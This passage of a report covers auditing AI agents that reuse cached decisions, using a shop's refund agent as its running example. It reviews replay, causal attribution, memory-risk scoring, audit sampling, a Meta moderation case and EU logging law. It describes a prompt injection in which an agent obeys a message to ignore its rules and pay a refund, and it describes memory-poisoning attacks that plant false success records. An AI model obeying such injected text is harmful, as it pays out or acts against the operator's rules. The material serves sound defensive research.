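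In Chernov's example, a compliance officer asks for a regulatory report, and the system must choose a program to write it. An ordinary log would show only which program ran. The decision artifact also shows that the system rejected one alternative because it wasn't trusted enough and another because it would have broken a rule about where the data may be kept. Rejected options are worth recording for refunds too, because a log of actions alone would omit the clearance check.

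Chernov tested a prototype on decisions based on published access and configuration policies. An auditor could answer all six of the paper's audit questions from the decision artifact, but only two from an ordinary policy checker's log. Since Chernov chose both the questions and the format, the result mostly confirms that the format works as intended. The prototype could also rederive every decision from its artifact alone, but those decisions followed explicit rules. A language model's judgment of a photo of a cracked lid can't be rederived that way.

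A reuse record adds the details of each later use. The table shows how one might look for Thursday's refund.

| Field | Entry for Thursday's refund |
|---|---|
| Use | Thursday, 5 March 2026, 14:02; direct reuse, no model call |
| Source entry | Entry 812, which the refund agent created on Monday, 2 March |
| Original inputs | Message about a cracked lid; delivery on 25 February; full-price item |
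| Original decision and reason | Approve; customer reported damage within 30 days; clearance exclusion doesn't apply |
| Model and policy on Monday | Model version A, returns policy 6 |
| Model and policy on Thursday | Model version A, returns policy 7 |
| New inputs | Message about a cracked lid; order number; delivery date not looked up |
| Match score | 0.97, with a threshold of 0.95 |
| Checks passed | Similarity only |
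| Result | 34 euros refunded |
| Later uses of entry 812 | 12 more refunds by Friday evening, each with a link to its own record |

The manager can now see that the policy changed between the two decisions and that the agent never looked up the second delivery date. These facts are good reasons to examine the refund, though they don't prove it was wrong.

The record should contain the values the agent read, because the order database may have changed since Monday. It should also link Thursday's refund back to entry 812, so the shop can trace the reason for it, and link entry 812 forward to every other refund that came from it, so the shop can find those customers. If the agent turned any of those refunds into a new entry or lesson, the record should list that too.

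For guided reuse, the record should list every past case in the prompt, along with its label and position. Even then, the record wouldn't show which case, if any, changed the decision.

### Replaying a log and deciding again

An auditor can reconstruct a whole run from a detailed enough log. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system built on event sourcing. In event sourcing, a program saves every change as an event in an append-only log and computes the current state by replaying the log from the beginning. Each event in ActiveGraph records what happened, what produced it, when, and which earlier event caused it.

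Nakajima demonstrates this with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run produces 671 events, including the requests and replies of 103 model calls. An auditor can trace a revenue claim in the final memo to the model call that produced it and to a source document.

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so ActiveGraph doesn't call the model again when it replays a run. It stores each reply under a hash of the full request and returns that reply when the same request comes up. In strict mode, it also compares the replay with the original log, event by event, and reports the first difference. A strict replay with no differences proves that the system can reproduce the run from its log.

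A successful replay doesn't prove that the run was right, because it reuses every model decision in the log. A mistaken refund will replay without any differences. The replay can show exactly what information the agent had on Monday, but to test whether that information justified a refund, someone has to make the decision again, with a new model call or a human judgment.

In ActiveGraph, an auditor can fork a run, which copies the log up to a chosen event and then continues live. This lets the auditor change something at step 150 of a 200-step run without rerunning the first 149 steps. But ActiveGraph's default replay mode calls the model only for requests that have changed. An auditor who used that mode to rerun a refund decision with the same prompt would get the old answer back and could mistake it for independent agreement. Any audit of a reused decision has to bypass the cache for that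 decision.

The auditor also has to test each decision against the facts and rules that applied that day. Monday's decision needs Monday's facts and policy 6, while Thursday's refund needs policy 7 and Thursday's delivery date, which the agent never looked up. Monday's approval was right and Thursday's was wrong, so the error was in matching Thursday's request to Monday's decision. The shop should add the policy version and delivery date to the conditions for reuse, and check the other refunds that matched in the same way. If Monday's approval had been wrong too, the shop should also withdraw the cached entry and review everything that came from it.

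A correct outcome on Thursday wouldn't show that the cached decision was sound either. Monday's agent might have overlooked a clearance exclusion that didn't apply to Thursday's kettle. An auditor who re-decided only the latest use would miss that mistake.

### Finding the step that mattered

When a new decision reveals an error, the next task is to find the error's source. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but that step only carries out the agent's earlier decision to pay. Asking a model to read the transcript and pick the responsible step works badly. On a benchmark Shah cites, the best method found the right step only about 14% of the time.

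Shah's system instead returns to a step, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. If the agent paid in the original run but refuses in most reruns from one step, the outcome probably depended on a choice at or after that step.

Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it. Even a harmless greeting at the start can seem to matter, because starting again from there gives the agent another chance at the real decision. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference, after which the outcome is settled.

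Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes, such as a wrong payment that requires it to both misread the delivery date and skip a final check. Correcting either mistake prevents the payment, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah's system can also divide the blame by measuring how much each step adds to the risk in many combinations with the others. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps, it gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step almost nothing. The three shares added up to very close to the correct total of 0.91.

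So far, the evidence comes from artificial cases with known answers and from simulated tools. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real failures. Shah also excludes tools with real effects, and an audit of refunds would have to simulate the payment to avoid paying customers again.

This method has difficulty with reused decisions. On a direct cache hit, the agent makes no new choice, so rerunning the lookup returns the same entry. The auditor has to replace the lookup with a fresh decision. Even then, if a false belief leads the model to the same wrong answer every time, the outcome stays the same and the method finds no responsible step.

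An auditor can learn more by editing the agent's history than by having the agent choose again. The auditor could remove Monday's refund from the prompt, or change its label, and see whether Thursday's decision changes. This also works when the history contains no faulty step and a correct decision led to a later mistake.

### Estimating the effect of one memory

Testing every memory this way takes a lot of computing. If the agent reads four past cases before each decision, the auditor has to rerun the rest of the task at least four times per decision. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs these tests in advance and trains a small model to predict the results.

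To create the training data, the researchers pause an agent just before it acts and continue the run in two versions. One keeps the original memories. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove anything suspicious while keeping its harmless content. The researchers then record whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or turned a failed task into a successful one. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

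The trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, uses only information available before the agent acts. It gives each memory a risk score for each of the four effects. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

DriftGuard caught 55% to 73% of harmful memories on three benchmarks when GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent and the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless memories. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and a few examples, caught 40% to 56%. DriftGuard's lowest result was on MPBench, where only about 4% of memories were harmful. With so few harmful memories, roughly four out of five alarms would be false, so an alarm is a reason to check a memory but not to delete it automatically.

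DriftGuard did much better as a defense. One attack, based on the MemoryGraft method of planting false records of success described earlier, succeeded in 48%, 23% and 20% of tasks on three benchmarks when there was no defense. DriftGuard lowered these rates to between 4% and 6% and helped the agents complete more of their real tasks. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, while testing each memory directly took roughly 20 times as long.

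These results may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. The training data came from deliberate attacks, and an outdated decision may contain nothing suspicious for the language model to remove. DriftGuard also tests one memory at a time. If the agent has Monday's mistaken refund and a later copy of it, removing either one leaves the other in the prompt, so the agent may act the same way both times and neither memory will appear to matter. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how memories interact. If an agent copies its own decisions, an auditor would need to remove related entries together.

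### How long a bad entry can survive

A re-decision audit takes a random sample of reused decisions, makes each one again from scratch, and compares the new decision with the old one. Surplus, one of the cache designs described earlier, estimates its overall error rate in a similar way. An operator also needs to know how long a bad entry is likely to last.

Suppose the operator audits a share p of all uses, and a fresh run exposes the error with probability d. Each use then has a chance of p × d of revealing the bad entry. The probability that the entry survives n uses is

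(1 − pd)ⁿ.

If the operator audits 1% of uses and a fresh run exposes 80% of errors, each use of a bad entry has a probability pd = 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 of exposing it. The entry has a 96% chance of going undetected through 5 uses, a 45% chance through 100, and a 2% chance through 500. On average, it takes 1 / 0.008 = 125 uses to find it.

This kind of audit works well for busy entries but misses most of the rare ones. Suppose the shop has 20 entries it uses 500 times a month each, and 1,000 entries it uses five times each. That makes 15,000 uses a month, so a 1% audit checks 150. About 100 of those checks go to the 20 busy entries, and the other 50 are spread over the 1,000 rare ones, so around 950 rare entries get no check. If 2% of the rare entries are wrong, those 20 entries produce nearly 100 wrong decisions a month, and the audit finds about one of the 20 in that time.

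The shop therefore needs to sample by entry as well as by use. It could, for example, re-decide each entry just before its first reuse. With d at 0.8, this would catch about 16 of the 20 bad entries before they affected another customer. It would take 1,000 extra runs, a fifth of the rare entries' monthly uses, so the shop would keep most of the savings from caching. If that is still too many runs, the shop could check every rare entry that leads to a large payment and a random share of the others. It would also continue sampling by use, because an entry that was right at first can become wrong later.

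### When the auditor makes the same mistake

The formula assumes that every audit has the same independent chance of exposing an error. This assumption is too optimistic if the model making the new decision relies on the same false information as the original model. Suppose it repeats the same fifth of the errors every time and never repeats the rest. On average, d is still 0.8, but no number of audits will expose the repeated errors.

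The table compares three cases, all with 1% of uses audited. The value of 0.33 comes from the mortgage tests described earlier, in which GPT-5.5 repeated about two-thirds of its mistakes.

| Uses of a bad entry | Survival, d = 0.8 | Survival if one error in five always repeats | Survival, d = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 100 | 45% | 49% | 72% |
| 500 | 2% | 21% | 19% |

In the middle case, a fifth of bad entries survive no matter how much the operator samples. A different model might catch some of them, although models from different companies can also share mistakes. A person should review at least some of the sample, deciding each case before seeing the stored verdict.

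An entry that is wrong for only some customers is also hard to find. If it gives the wrong answer to one customer in ten, a randomly chosen use is ten times less likely to expose the error than if it were wrong for everyone. With the original 1% audit and d at 0.8, such an entry has a 67% chance of going undetected through 500 uses. Auditors can improve detection by using the reuse record to choose more cases with low match scores, missing facts or old policy versions. They still need a random sample to find errors that nobody thought to look for.

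When the auditing model's decision differs from the reused one, either could be wrong. Suppose 2% of reused decisions are wrong, and the auditing model catches 80% of those but also gets 2% of the correct ones wrong. In 1,000 audits, it would catch 16 of the 20 errors but also differ from about 20 correct decisions, so more than half of the differences would be the auditor's mistakes. The shop should stop reusing a decision when the audit differs from it, but should have someone examine the case before replacing the decision.

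The auditing model should start without the stored verdict or any other past cases in its prompt, because either could bias it toward the same answer. It should also look up the current facts itself, including those the agent skipped.

### When successful appeals leave the entry in place

An audit protects later customers only if its result reaches the stored entry. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case at Meta where that didn't happen. The Board is an independent body that reviews some of the company's decisions about what people may post.

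Meta keeps "banks" of images that human reviewers have found to break its rules. The company converts each image into a hash and can automatically remove posts that contain a matching image. This process reuses a human decision directly, with no language model involved.

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user there posted a cartoon of the national police crest showing officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organizations, and Meta's system removed the post in January 2022. A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't have helped, because the images were the same. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers have to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, but that safeguard didn't prevent the mistake.

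Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon, and human reviewers judged each one afresh and reversed 210 of them (98%). Each reversal exposed the error, but Meta restored only the individual posts and left the image in the bank. The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry.

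The user whose case reached the Board was one of the few who had lost their appeals. Meta had upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence, and later accepted that both decisions were wrong. After the Board took up the case, Meta also reversed the remaining removals and any penalties on users' accounts. Meta counted the total number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it, so the public doesn't know how many people lost a post and never appealed.

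The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger a review of the stored image, that Meta limit how long this review takes, and that Meta publish error rates for its banks under each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta agreed to the first recommendation in part. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. Meta also said it would work toward a review time limit for each bank, but not a single limit for all of them. Some established banks already flagged entries with many appeals within 48 hours.

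Meta refused to publish the error rates. It argued that figures for one part of its moderation system could mislead, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That can happen, but in this case the later step corrected the decisions on 210 posts and did not fix the cause. An error rate for the bank would have measured that problem.

In the refund case, a circuit breaker would help with wrong refusals but not with wrong approvals, which customers rarely report. The shop would have to find those through random audits.

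### What EU law will require

Some operators in the European Union will soon have a legal duty to keep logs. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not an ordinary refund agent.

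This duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. These dates reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments from July 2026. The amendments, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also allow the Commission to limit the logging duty for some Annex I products if other EU laws already provide equivalent protection.

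Article 12 doesn't mention cached decisions, match scores or source entries. Regulators could reasonably argue that a log that omits reuse doesn't help identify risks, but the article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, which compare data such as faces with a database of known people. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. These logs are close to a reuse record, because the systems also match a new input to a stored entry, but they don't have to show where that entry came from or whether it was right.

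The minimum storage period for logs could also be too short. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the same minimum for the companies that provide such systems. An agent might reuse a decision for much longer. If the operator deletes the original log after six months but keeps the cached entry for two years, an auditor can see that the agent reused the decision but can no longer check why the agent made it. Operators should therefore count the storage period for the original log from the agent's last use of the entry.
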